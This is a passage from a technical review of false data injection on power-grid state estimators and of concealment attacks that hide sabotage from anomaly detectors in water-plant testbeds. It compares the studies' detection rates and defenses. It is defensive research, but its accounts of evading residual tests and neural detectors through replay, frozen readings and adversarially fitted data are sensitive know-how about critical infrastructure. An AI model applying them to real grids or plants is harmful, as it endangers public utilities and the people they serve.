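The 2011 journal version of Liu, Ning and Reiter's paper gives the number of meters an attacker would have to control. In the 300-bus system, 4 of the 1,122 meters are enough to introduce some undetected error, and at most 27 are needed to introduce a chosen one in any single state variable. The grid as a whole has many redundant measurements, but some parts have few, because most buses have few neighbors and only a few meters register any one bus's angle.

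Those figures are for an attacker who can choose which meters to compromise. An attacker who controls a random 30% of the meters has about a 0.6 probability of being able to make an undetectable change in the 300-bus system, but only about 0.1 in a 118-bus system.

The attacker also needs H, which changes whenever a line goes out of service, for maintenance or by accident. Normally only the control center has the current version. Many of the meters are in guarded substations, so the attacker has to get into those or alter the readings on their way to the estimator. Liu, Ning and Reiter list these obstacles, add that experienced operators might notice something odd, and conclude that such attacks pose no immediate threat to power grids.

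They also name the linear model as a limitation, because the real equations for alternating current are nonlinear and the difference matters in large grids. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, show that false readings can still pass the test when the equations are nonlinear. In the triangle, the readings that satisfy P12 + P23 = P13 form a plane, and the residual measures the distance from it. In a nonlinear grid, the readings that satisfy the equations form a curved surface instead. The residual measures the distance from that surface, so false readings that lie on it pass.

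Xiao and Weng simulated grids of 14 to 200 buses and an attacker who had past readings and the textbook power-flow equations but no data on the lines. The false readings passed the residual test 92–97% of the time and a learned detector based on reconstruction error 95–98% of the time. Larger falsifications passed the residual test less often. Both thresholds were set to let about 95% of genuine readings through, so the detectors did little better than chance. Access mattered much more than nonlinearity. In the 14-bus system, success fell sharply when the attacker could change fewer than a certain number of readings.

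The objection that the grid's topology changes is stronger. When H changes, false measurements that fit the old H will usually leave a residual. An attacker who learns the grid from recordings also needs enough of them, and Xiao and Weng's attacker did worse as the number of records fell from 1,440 to 144. The number of meters is an obstacle only to an attacker who has to reach them one by one, because an intruder on the server that collects the readings has access to all of them.

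### Detectors that learn what the grid usually does

The residual test checks whether the readings in one snapshot agree with each other, not whether 2.6 units is a believable demand at bus 3 at four in the morning. Learned detectors can check this, some by comparing each snapshot with the hours before it and others by learning the usual pattern of load across the grid. Graph neural networks have the grid's connections built into their structure, so they evaluate each bus together with its neighbors.

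Researchers often report the results as an F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are real, and a perfect score is 1. *Graph Neural Networks Based Detection of Stealth False Data Injection Attacks* (2021) reports F1 scores 3.1 to 4.4 percentage points above those of earlier methods on three test systems. The score can hide large differences in false alarms. In *Joint Detection and Localization of Stealth False Data Injection Attacks* (2021), two graph networks had similar F1 scores, but one produced almost twice as many false alarms as the other on the 118-bus system and five times as many on the 300-bus system.

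These scores come from false data designed to evade only the residual test. An attacker who also has the learned detector can adjust the data until it classifies them as normal. This weakness of neural networks is best known from images, where tiny changes to the pixels can change the label. The *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) explains that the image methods don't carry over directly because small changes that ignore the physics would set off the residual test. *ConAML* (2020) was an early study of this kind of constraint, covering power grids and a water plant, where the detectors face a similar problem.

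The attacker still has many options under this constraint. In the triangle, the attacker can adjust the false data in only two directions without changing the residual, but in a large grid there are hundreds.

In *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) tested four standard ways of hardening a neural detector on systems of 14, 30 and 118 buses. One was adversarial training, in which the detector is trained on examples designed to fool it. Their attacker has full knowledge of the detector and can falsify up to half of the state variables. The hardened detectors had accuracies between 0.895 and 0.989 on genuine readings and ordinary false data, but all four scored 0 on all three systems when the false data was designed to fool them.

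*Pseudo-Feature Padding* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for the defender. The tests used linear grid models of 14 to 300 buses and an attacker who knows the detector and its training data. A plain neural detector caught 30–40% of the false data fitted to evade it, and adversarial training raised this to 59–64%. The paper's own defense adds invented values to each set of readings before the detector sees it. These values are drawn at random from the statistics of the less important readings. With this padding, the detector caught 92–96%.

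The two studies appear to disagree about adversarial training, which scores around 60% in one and 0 in the other. The most likely reason is that their attackers differ. Chen and colleagues let the attacker keep probing the hardened detector and fit the data again, while Riya and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defense for future work.

The same gap makes the padding result hard to interpret. The attacker doesn't know about the padding, and this may account for most of the benefit, since padding with zeros instead of random values did about as well (93–95%). Chen and colleagues count an earlier random-padding method among the static defenses that a sophisticated attacker can get around.

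### False data that are too clean

An attacker can often evade detection without the detector's files. In *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker with no model of the grid and no access to its detectors, only past and present readings from the sensors under their control. They tested the attack on the 300-bus system with a year of hourly demand from PJM, a large US grid operator. Averaged over attackers who controlled 10%, 30%, 60% and 100% of the sensors, the machine-generated data evaded ten learned detectors 84% of the time.

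The residual test flagged about one in six of the false snapshots. One probable reason is that the attacker couldn't change every reading, and a genuine flow measurement next to a falsified bus can expose the mismatch.

*Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) presents a better way to catch some machine-generated false data. The tests used nonlinear grid models with 14 and 118 buses, load records from Texas, and three published false-data generators that need past readings but no model of the grid. Learned detectors trained on classical false data (a = H·c) had F1 scores of 0.96 to 1.00 on that data, but only 0 to 0.69 on the generated data. The residual test caught at most 5% of the generated data, which is about its false alarm rate.

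But the generated data's residuals were much too small. In the 14-bus system, the test statistic had a median of 40 for genuine readings and medians between 2 and 10 for generated data, with an alarm threshold of 57. A network trained to minimize squared error learns to produce the average reading for a given situation, and averaging removes most of the meter noise.

The operator can detect the generated data with little extra effort by adding a lower threshold and investigating readings that fit the model too well. This two-sided test caught 89–99% of that data with a false alarm rate of about 4%, and it needs no attack examples or machine learning. Standard anomaly detectors applied to the same residuals caught at most 6%, because they look for points far from the normal ones and the generated points were clustered in the middle.

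When the researchers replaced the bell-shaped meter noise with other kinds, detection fell to 70–88%, still far better than the one-sided test. They did not test attackers who know about the lower threshold. The two-sided test also can't detect classical false data, because adding H·c to genuine readings leaves their noise, and therefore their residual, unchanged.

### Protected meters and phasor units

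Protecting meters is the only one of these defenses whose effect follows directly from the algebra. It works without predicting what the attacker will do, as long as the protected readings are genuine when they reach the estimator. Ensuring this requires tamper-resistant equipment and authentication of the data in transit, and Chen and colleagues describe the capital cost as high. In the 300-bus system, blocking every direction in which false data can pass the check would take about 300 independent protected meters, more than a quarter of the total.

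Partial protection still helps because it forces the attacker to compromise more of the remaining meters. The sharp fall in Xiao and Weng's experiment suggests that this effect can be large. An operator can begin with the places where an attacker would need to compromise very few meters to introduce an undetected error.

Phasor measurement units measure the voltage angle directly, using satellite time so that readings from distant substations are comparable. In the triangle, comparing the readings of units at bus 2 and the reference bus would give x2 and remove one undetectable direction, as the protected meter on line 1–2 did.

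However, a phasor unit's data is only as trustworthy as the connection that carries it. Islam and colleagues assume that each monitored bus has a phasor unit beside its conventional equipment, and that an attacker who compromises the bus can falsify both. Under that assumption, the phasor unit provides no independent check on the conventional measurements. It would need separate protection or a separate path to the control center to provide one.

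### Changing the lines themselves

The remaining defense, an example of moving-target defense, deliberately creates a problem for attackers similar to the one they face when the topology changes. Some transmission lines have devices that can adjust their reactance, which determines how much power flows for a given difference in angle. If the operator changes these settings from time to time, H changes too, and false data fitted to the old H may no longer pass.

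In the triangle, suppose that the operator lowers the reactance of line 1–3 by a fifth, so that its flow becomes 1.25·x3. The readings must now satisfy

P12 + P23 = 0.8·P13

The attacker, unaware of this, still adds 0.3 to both P23 and P13. The left side rises by 0.3 and the right side by 0.24, leaving a mismatch of 0.06. This is so close to the meter noise that the residual test, at a false alarm rate of 0.5%, detects it only about 17% of the time. If the operator halves the reactance instead, the mismatch grows to 0.15 and the test detects it about 99% of the time.

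Even then, one false change passes the check. Adding some amount to P12 and subtracting it from P23 leaves both sides unchanged. Choosing other settings can't fix this, because the old and new sets of valid readings are both planes in three dimensions, and two such planes always share a line. A grid needs at least twice as many meters as state variables to exclude every old pattern. The 300-bus system has enough meters, but that doesn't guarantee that every old pattern is excluded.

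Larger changes are easier to detect but make the grid more expensive to run. Chen and colleagues measured this trade-off on the 14-bus system, with adjustable devices on seven lines. They also tried replacing the single neural detector with ten different detectors that vote, since false data designed to evade one may not evade the others.

| Defense | Share of fitted false data caught | Rise in operating cost |
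|---|---|---|
| Small line changes with the residual test | 9% | 0.1% |
| Large line changes with the residual test | over 99% | 1.6% |
| Ten neural detectors, lines unchanged | 94% | none |
| Ten neural detectors and small line changes | over 99% | 0.1% |

The combination looks like good value, but the cost figures exclude buying and maintaining the devices, which Chen and colleagues assume are already installed.

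The bigger reservation is that the false data were fitted to the old line settings and the old detector, so the test measures only what happens before the attacker adapts. Chen and colleagues cite estimates that changing the settings every few hours is often enough to stay ahead of an attacker who has to learn them from readings. But an intruder who can read the new settings in the control center doesn't have to learn them this way, and the defense then fails for the same reason as a leaked watermark. *Stealth Attacks Against Moving Target Defense for Smart Grid* (2024) studies attacks that allow for the changes, and *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) studies how to defend against such attacks.

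## Water testbeds: hiding an attack from a neural-network detector

Engineers can write down how the readings in a power grid depend on each other. Water networks obey physical laws too, but modeling one town's pipes, pumps and customers by hand is slow, so many researchers have let neural networks learn the relations from old readings instead. An attacker with access to old readings can learn the same relations. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) tested such attacks in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* and found that the attacker could hide very well, sometimes with control of only a few sensors.

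### From 43 readings to one number

Two of the study's authors, Riccardo Taormina and Stefano Galelli, had published the detector in 2018. It is an autoencoder trained only on normal readings. At each time step, the network receives the readings of all n sensors, passes them through layers that hold fewer than n values, and outputs n values. Training adjusts the network until its output matches its input as closely as possible. The narrow layers can't hold every reading separately, so the network has to rely on regularities in the data, such as how flow and pressure change together when a pump starts.

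In operation, the detector calculates the mean squared error

ε = (d1² + d2² + … + dn²) / n

where d1 is the difference between the first sensor's reading and the network's output for it, and so on. The threshold is the 99.5th percentile of ε in the training records. The detector raises an alarm when the mean of ε over an averaging window exceeds this threshold.

Suppose a detector monitors 43 sensors, each scaled from 0 to 1, with a typical error of 0.03. Then ε is normally about 0.0009, and a threshold of 0.002 leaves some room for noise. If an attack raises one sensor's error to 0.2, that sensor contributes 0.04/43, or about 0.0009, and the total of 0.0018 stays below the threshold. An error of 0.4 contributes four times as much and sets off the alarm. Since the detector compares only the average with the threshold, an attacker doesn't have to make every false reading perfect.

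Erba and colleagues also tested a long short-term memory (LSTM) network and a convolutional network. The LSTM processes readings in order and carries information from one time step to the next. The convolutional network slides small filters along the readings to pick out short patterns. Both output a value for each sensor, and the detector again compares the squared errors with a threshold.

### A simulated town and a working miniature

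BATADAL, the Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms, was a competition in 2016 and 2017 based on a simulated water network called C-Town. The 43 variables in its dataset are seven tank levels, 12 pressures, and the flow and on-off state of 11 pumps and a valve. The data cover a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. The organizers had already concealed many of the attacks by hand, so Erba and colleagues simulated the attacks again without that concealment so they could add their own.

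WADI, short for Water Distribution, is a real but scaled-down network at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, with two elevated reservoirs, six consumer tanks and three PLCs. The researchers used 82 of its sensors and left out the stage that only returns water for reuse. Their data covered two weeks of normal operation, recorded once per second, and two days that included 15 attacks.

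Without concealment, the autoencoder had a recall of 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI, so it missed about 40% and 32% of the attack time, respectively. Its false alarm rate was about 1% on both.

The attackers in these tests manipulate the plant and falsify what the PLCs report to the SCADA system, which feeds the detector. One replays readings from the same time of day on an earlier, normal day. Another knows the detector fully and adjusts the readings until the detector's error is low enough to avoid an alarm. The least informed attacker knows only that the plant uses a detector of this general kind, and trains a separate neural network on recorded normal readings to make abnormal ones look normal.

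When the attacker controlled every sensor, replay cut the detector's recall to 0 on BATADAL and 0.07 on WADI. An attacker who knew the detector cut recall to 0.14 on BATADAL and 0.07 on WADI, while one who didn't know it cut recall to 0.14 on BATADAL and 0.31 on WADI.

### Why partial replay raises more alarms

The ranking changed completely when the attacker controlled only some of the sensors. The table gives the detector's recall, so lower numbers are better for the attacker.

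| Sensors under the attacker's control | Replay | Attacker who knows the detector | Attacker who doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, 25 of 43 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| BATADAL, 10 of 43 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| BATADAL, 4 of 43 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| BATADAL, one PLC | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI, 30 of 82 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| WADI, 10 of 82 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| WADI, 4 of 82 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
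| WADI, one PLC | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

On BATADAL, replaying readings from 25 sensors to hide the attack made it easier to detect. The detector flagged 94% of the attack time, compared with 60% when the attacker did nothing to hide.

For example, two pressure gauges on the same pipe might normally agree, both reading 0.3 when the pump is off and 0.7 when it is on. The attacker turns the pump on and replays 0.3 on one gauge, while the other still reports 0.7. Each value is ordinary, but the combination never occurred in the training records. A network that has learned that the two are equal might output 0.5 for both, an error of 0.2 on each gauge, including the one the attacker did not alter. Together these errors add 0.08/43 to ε, which raises it to about 0.0027 and sets off the alarm.

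Erba's limit of about 95% of the readings, below which replay makes an attack easier to detect, is approximate. On BATADAL, replaying 35 of the 43 sensors (81%) still raised recall slightly, to 0.69. But replaying 40 sensors (93%) cut the LSTM detector's recall from 0.63 to 0.26 and the convolutional detector's from 0.67 to 0.32.

WADI was an exception in that replaying ten or fewer sensors lowered recall, though replaying between 15 and 60 raised it there too. One plausible reason is that the researchers assumed the attacker controlled the most useful sensors, so replaying a handful may have removed the readings that caused the alarm while adding few contradictions.

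An intruder at a pumping station would more likely control all the readings its PLC reports than a hand-picked set of sensors. When the attacker was limited to one PLC's readings, replay worked well on BATADAL and barely at all on WADI. The readings at one station depend mainly on each other, so replaying them all together can be fairly consistent, but this evidently varies with the plant's layout.

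The single-PLC attackers in the table could still read the other stations' data. When Erba and colleagues took this access away, the attacker who didn't know the detector did slightly worse: the detector's recall was 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI. Encrypting the other stations' traffic would therefore have helped the defender only a little.

### False readings that fit the genuine ones

The two more elaborate methods avoid the contradiction between the gauges. The attacker chooses false readings that agree with the genuine ones they don't control, instead of inserting an old value. The autoencoder measures only how well a combination of readings fits the correlations it has learned, so false readings that fit well enough pass as normal.

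The attacker's network trains on data from the same plant as the detector, so it can learn much the same correlations. This probably explains why the false readings also worked on detectors of a different design. Keeping the design secret would not have protected either the LSTM detector or the convolutional one. When the uninformed attacker controlled all sensors, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 for the LSTM detector and from 0.67 to 0.18 for the convolutional one.

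The attacker also does not need a long recording. With a tenth of the normal records, the uninformed attacker cut the autoencoder's recall to about 0.25 on both data sets. On WADI, this worked better than using all the records, perhaps because the plant is small and repetitive and the network generalized better from fewer examples.

Defenders might be able to detect some false readings by their unusually low error. In one WADI attack that the researchers plotted, the uninformed attacker's readings had an error near zero for part of the attack, while the error of the informed attacker's readings stayed fairly close to the threshold. Liu, Wu and Liu caught overly clean false data in power-grid models by adding a lower threshold. A similar threshold might work for water systems, but Erba and colleagues did not try it.

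They tried the attack on the running testbed. After collecting 15 hours of normal readings from 62 sensors, they ran the detector for seven hours without an attack, and it raised two ten-minute false alarms. At that rate, it would raise about seven a day, as in the tank example. They then manipulated the plant in five ways, for between one and 22 minutes. The detector caught four of the five when the readings were genuine and none when either kind of attacker falsified them.

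The uninformed attacker's method took milliseconds on average to calculate the false readings, which was fast enough for the attack. But the trial was small, both attackers controlled every sensor, and the researchers simulated the falsification instead of intercepting messages on the plant's network.

### A separate threshold for every sensor

If averaging over all sensors makes hiding easier, a detector with a separate threshold for each sensor should do better. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2020) attacked such a detector in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*. Their data came from SWaT, a miniature six-stage water treatment plant at the same Singapore university as WADI. The data cover seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks, some meant to overflow tanks or burst pipes. An LSTM network predicted each reading from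 the previous ones, and the detector summed each sensor's recent residuals.

The researchers merged attacks that ran into each other, leaving 34. When the detector monitored 12 flow and level sensors, it caught 24 of them, and the attacker could hide 23 of those by falsifying 2.87 sensors on average. When it also monitored pumps and valves, 26 signals in all, it caught 29, and the attacker could hide 27 of those by falsifying 3.74 signals on average. Plain replay required falsifying 10.26 signals on average and failed in six cases.

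Separate thresholds did not stop a well-informed attacker, but attacks with widespread effects were harder to hide. With 12 sensors monitored, the attacker had to falsify an average of 5.63 sensors to hide an attack that had set off alarms on six or more of them, compared with 1.4 for the other attacks. In the few cases where the attacker failed to hide an attack, the cause was noise it could not predict in sensors it did not control.

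Zizzo and colleagues also trained a new detector of the same design on the same data and tested the old false readings on it. Of the 23 hidden attacks, 18 stayed hidden, but only 15 of the 27 did. A plant could therefore run several separately trained networks to catch more of these attacks, although an attacker who obtained all the networks could fit the false readings to all of them.

This attacker knows a great deal about both the detector and how the plant will respond to an attack that hasn't happened yet. The data are also easier than a working plant's, because the researchers left out several chemical sensors that had drifted so far between the normal week and the attack days that ordinary readings looked abnormal.

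### When replayed messages cause errors

Changing numbers in a stored table is simpler than changing messages while a plant is running. In *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Murillo and colleagues (2024) simulated C-Town again, this time with an emulated network between the PLCs and the SCADA server. They launched 25 concealment attacks against an autoencoder.

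Again, replaying several readings tended to make the attacks easier to detect, raising the detector's recall from 0.35 to 0.47 in one tank overflow and from 0.25 to 0.32 in another. But when the attacker replayed whole network messages for several readings at once, the communication software produced an error that froze some values while others replayed as planned. This accidentally hid the attacks better than an error-free replay, and recall fell to 0.26 and 0.05.

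So the error shouldn't reassure an operator much, but it does leave traces. A frozen level reading has no noise. A detector that also monitored the network might notice the failed exchange, but an autoencoder that receives only the process values could not.

The uninformed attacker's method from the earlier study gave mixed results. It cut recall from 0.25 to 0.11 in one overflow, but only from 0.86 to 0.81 and from 1.00 to 0.80 in two attacks that drained a tank. It also needed the readings from all the PLCs before it could calculate the false ones, so the researchers made the simulator pause until the attacker had them, which a real network would not do. The low recall figures from stored data are therefore better evidence about the detector than about what an intruder could achieve in practice.

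Erba, Murillo and colleagues make a similar objection to some other researchers' attacks. They think an attacker would rarely know in advance how a plant will respond to sabotage, although Zizzo and colleagues assume the attacker does. They see no particular obstacle to the methods that Erba's own group had published. They are judging their own work here, but they did run several of these methods on the emulated network.

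### Training on disguised attacks

Adversarial training, which had mixed results in the power-grid studies, is the usual remedy for a neural network that tiny changes can fool. Erba and colleagues argued in the first study that it doesn't apply here. Their detector learns only from normal readings, so it has no attack category to which disguised attacks could be assigned, and the defender has no attack samples to disguise.

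The first half of the argument is sound for a plain autoencoder, which would learn to reproduce any disguised attacks added to its training data, when the engineer wants it to reproduce them poorly. The second half is weaker, because a defender can produce samples in a simulator or testbed. Several groups have since tried some form of adversarial training.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) falsified readings from SWaT and WADI so that they passed both a neural detector and a set of fixed rules, such as one requiring a valve to open when a tank is low. This reduced the detectors' accuracy by about half on average. They then trained the detectors on such readings, but the attacks were still generally difficult to catch unless the falsification was large, which an attacker who wants to stay hidden will try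 to avoid.

*Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more optimistic result, 95% accuracy on SWaT. The researchers altered attack records to make 112,480 artificial samples, added these to the normal records and trained three classifiers. The best one found 34,060 of the 53,900 attack records, a recall of 0.63, with no false alarms. Another labeled every record normal and still had an accuracy of 88%. The researchers made the artificial samples from the same attacks they used for testing, and those attacks were not disguised, so the result is not evidence that the method can detect disguised attacks.

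Adversarial training can also use normal data alone. *ARTA* (Hojjati and Armanfard, 2026) uses one network to find short stretches of normal data that raise the detector's error most when replaced with neutral values. It then trains the detector to keep its error low despite these replacements. This should reduce false alarms from a faulty sensor. Concealment causes the opposite problem by keeping the error too low during a real attack, and this training does not teach the detector to raise it.

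*Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (Hu, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) addresses the shortage of attack samples. Its program repeatedly generates new attacks on a simulated chemical plant and a real robot arm, and the detector learns from the ones it gets wrong. In the final tests, the detector caught 89 of 103 attacks on the chemical plant and 38 of 44 on the robot. This is a good way to give defenders attacks to learn from, at least where a plant has a safe replica. But the program searches for attacks that push the process into unsafe states, so the scores don't show how the detector would handle readings designed to fool it.

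### What detectors catch in 2025 and 2026

The older scores are no longer the best available, but the tests differ so much that it is hard to say how much detectors have improved. The comparison in *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives an autoencoder an F1 score of only 0.31 on SWaT and 0.24 on WADI, and an LSTM network 0.42 and 0.29. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports 0.83 and 0.62 for its own detector. It attributes the lower WADI score partly to three of the 15 WADI attacks, which change the readings by less than the normal noise.

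Part of the confusion comes from scoring. Hojjati and Armanfard point out that a common scoring method inflated many earlier results because it is lenient about when a detector raises the alarm. A detector with high recall can also be nearly useless in practice if it raises too many false alarms. On HAI, another industrial benchmark, an autoencoder in *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) mostly had a recall above 0.8 but produced more than 700 false alarm events.

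Attacks can still be hidden from newer detectors, such as those built on graph neural networks. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) reports an attack that lowered the F1 scores of these networks by 36–50% on average, on test data that included SWaT. The attacker changed only the readings of the target sensor's neighbors, so protecting the target alone would not have stopped the attack.

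*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) shows that a detector can do well in an ordinary test and still miss many carefully designed attacks. The study used data from a hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels, where separate software assesses the condition of parts such as the pump and cooler. A fairly simple detector flagged 82.8% of random falsifications of a single channel. The researchers also examined sets of one to four channels that an attacker might control. In 64.7% of these cases, a small coordinated change could alter the software's assessment of a part while leaving the detector's residuals practically unchanged.

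Two newer neural detectors, GDN and TranAD, had no complete blind spots of this kind, but attacks tailored to them still succeeded in roughly a fifth to a third of 128 combinations of channels and parts. The researchers suggest calculating which combinations are weakest and checking those sensors first. On the simple detector, the first ten checks in this order found a median of four real failures, compared with none for ten checks in random order.

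The best recent result against concealed attacks on BATADAL comes from a detector made of about twenty formulas rather than a neural network. In *PIA* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026), a large language model reads a description of the plant and writes down relations that should hold between the readings, such as one linking a pump's flow to the pressure it adds. The model tests each relation on normal data and discards those that fit badly. The finished detector runs without the language model.

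The researchers used the competition's original data, in which most attacks include replayed or shifted readings.

| Detector | Recall on the BATADAL test attacks | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM network | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Autoencoder | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Relations written by Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Relations written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The older detectors typically caught the start of an attack but stopped detecting it once the concealment took effect. On the four test attacks with the clearest concealment, none of the six older methods kept the alarm on for more than 36% of any attack, while the relations written by Opus kept it on for 82–99%. In one of these attacks, the attacker replayed a pumping station's readings, which no longer matched the genuine pressure at a neighboring station on the same main.

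Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues attribute the gap to what each detector compares a false reading with. Most of the variation in a water network comes from daily demand and from pumps switching on and off, and a moderate falsification is small by comparison. The difference between two gauges on one main hardly varies, so the same falsification stands out. In the two-gauge example, if the gauges normally agree to within 0.01, a falsification of 0.2 is twenty times the usual difference.

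Testing the ideas on data mattered more than knowing about the plant. The F1 score of the Opus version fell by 0.28 without the tests, but still reached 0.86 when the researchers instead removed the plant description and signal names. The second result also makes it less likely that the model was just remembering a well-known benchmark.

One attack still set off the alarm for only 19% of its duration. It changed the tank level sent to a controller while the level reported to the SCADA system stayed in its normal range. The larger gap in the evidence is that the BATADAL attackers knew nothing about these relations. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues argue that an informed attacker would have to falsify every reading in a violated relation, often including readings well beyond the component under attack. That would be a serious obstacle for an intruder in one pumping station, but not for one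 on the SCADA server, who can replay every reading.

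## Six process-data detectors tested with simple false signals

Hiding an attack from the autoencoders required either a recording of nearly every sensor or a program that calculated suitable false readings during the attack. Erba and Tippenhauer tested whether much cruder false signals, such as a reading that never changes, would also work. They tried them on four published detectors in 2020 and on six in *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks* (2022). Most of the detectors missed signals that a human operator could easily have spotted.

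### Three kinds of consistency

Erba and Tippenhauer name three properties that a detector can check. Spatial consistency means that the sensors agree with each other, temporal consistency means that each value follows plausibly from the ones before it, and statistical consistency means that a sensor's average, spread and noise look the way they usually do.

Suppose a tank has a floor area of 10 square meters, with 60 cubic meters of water flowing in each hour and 30 flowing out. The level rises by 3 meters an hour, or 5 centimeters a minute. An attacker freezes the reported level at 2.00 meters. Ten minutes later the true level is 2.50 meters, 50 centimeters above the reading.

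A detector that checks only the level sensor may find nothing unusual. The value is in its normal range and never jumps, and the level really does stand still whenever inflow equals outflow. The one clue in that sensor's own data is statistical, because a real sensor flickers a little and a frozen one doesn't. A detector that also receives the two flows can calculate a mass balance:

change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time / floor area

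This gives an expected rise of 5 centimeters in the first minute. The reported rise is zero, so the residual is already minus 5 centimeters. The mass balance compares different sensors and tracks the level over time, so it tests both spatial and temporal consistency.

### Four detectors and a constant reading

Two of the four detectors in the 2020 study handle one sensor at a time, so they cannot check spatial consistency. PASAD (Aoudi and colleagues, 2018) turns each recent stretch of readings into a point and raises an alarm if the point lies too far from the center of the cluster that normal readings form. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) describes the other, an autoregressive detector that predicts a sensor's next value from its last twenty and keeps a running total of the residuals.

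The other two detectors combine readings from several sensors. Feng and colleagues' detector (2019) searches the plant's records for rules that always held in normal operation. Chen, Poskitt and Sun's detector (2018) is a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between normal and abnormal examples. Its input was three sensor values from a simulation of the SWaT plant and the same sensors' values 100 time steps later.

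A constant false reading lowered the autoregressive detector's recall from 0.28 to 0, the rule-based detector's from 0.47 to 0.0005, and PASAD's from 0.63 to 0.06. The support vector machine's recall was still 1.00.

The autoregressive detector failed because a constant signal is the easiest kind to predict, which left its residuals close to zero. PASAD had a more serious flaw, since it had evidently learned which values were common but not how one value leads to the next. It also missed random noise with the sensor's usual average and spread, although a tank level cannot jump up and down from one second to the next.

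Erba and Tippenhauer retrained the support vector machine with less information to find out why it had resisted the false signals. When they removed the later values, one version of the constant reading reduced its recall to 0. When they used only one sensor, every false signal they tried reduced its recall to 0.02 or less. When they trained it on normal data alone, it resisted constant readings as well as before. Its resistance therefore came from comparing several sensors at more than one time, and the attack examples in its training data were not essential.

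The success is still modest. Three simulated sensors are a much easier test than a whole plant, and replaying all three reduced recall to 0. The detector also flagged 4% of normal time steps, which would be about 58 false alarms a day at one check a minute.

The rule-based detector's failure is better evidence about this kind of detector than about the original software. The original code was not public, so Erba and Tippenhauer rebuilt it from the published description. They couldn't reproduce the original results on SWaT or WADI, and they tested their version on BATADAL, where its performance was comparable.

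### Six detectors, one property at a time

The 2022 study left out the support vector machine and added three neural detectors of the kinds that earlier concealment attacks had fooled. Each false signal now broke mainly one property. Replaying only some sensors breaks spatial consistency. Replaying all of them in shuffled order breaks temporal consistency, since every snapshot is genuine but the sequence is impossible. Freezing the readings breaks statistical consistency. Erba's dissertation, which includes the study, gives the recall of each detector on BATADAL:

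| Detector | No concealment | Shuffled replay | Frozen readings | Replay of some sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.00 | not applicable |
| PASAD | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.47 | not applicable |
| Learned rules | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.00 | missed |
| Autoencoder | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | caught |
| LSTM network | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.00 | caught |
| Convolutional network | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | caught |

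No detector caught all three signals. The LSTM network did best, catching two, but counting shuffled replay as one of them is generous because it reduced the network's recall by about two-fifths.

Every detector except PASAD missed frozen readings. The neural networks probably missed them because frozen readings repeat the last snapshot before the attack, which is a normal combination of values that a network trained on normal data reproduces well no matter how often it repeats.

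A constant false reading fooled PASAD in 2020 but made it more sensitive in 2022 because the constants were different. The 2020 value was the sensor's long-run average, which lies near the center of PASAD's cluster, while the 2022 value was the sensor's last reading, which could be well away from the center. Erba confirms that PASAD's recall falls if a sensor freezes near its average.

Frozen readings are worth checking for even in a plant that isn't under attack. Industrial equipment commonly treats the last value as current when updates stop, so an ordinary network fault can also freeze readings.

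### A detector built around the three properties

Erba and Tippenhauer then combined two simple detectors and raised an alarm whenever either one did. The first is a linear model, fitted to normal data, that predicts the seven tank levels in BATADAL with the help of 24 other sensors. The second raises an alarm when a sensor varies much less than it did in normal operation. (Other researchers go further and try to recognize each sensor by its noise.)

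The combination had a recall of 1.00 on both frozen readings and shuffled replay, and 0.96 on false readings from the neural network in the earlier concealment study. Its recall on attacks with no concealment was 0.61. Hiding an attack in one of these ways therefore made it easier for the combination to catch. Each part caught attacks that the other missed. On shuffled replay, for example, the linear model caught everything and the check on variation caught nothing.

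The combination did no better than the plain autoencoder on unconcealed attacks, so its only advantage was in catching false data. Its designers also knew which false signals they would test it on. The detector would probably miss a complete replay in the original order, because that preserves all three properties.

The study also left out attackers who know the detector. In *White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), Erba and Tippenhauer used SWaT data to test such attackers against five kinds of detector, including a support vector machine and a linear model adapted from their own. They found that these attackers could completely evade a wide range of detectors while falsifying fewer samples than the crude signals required.

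### Rules from physics and from the control program

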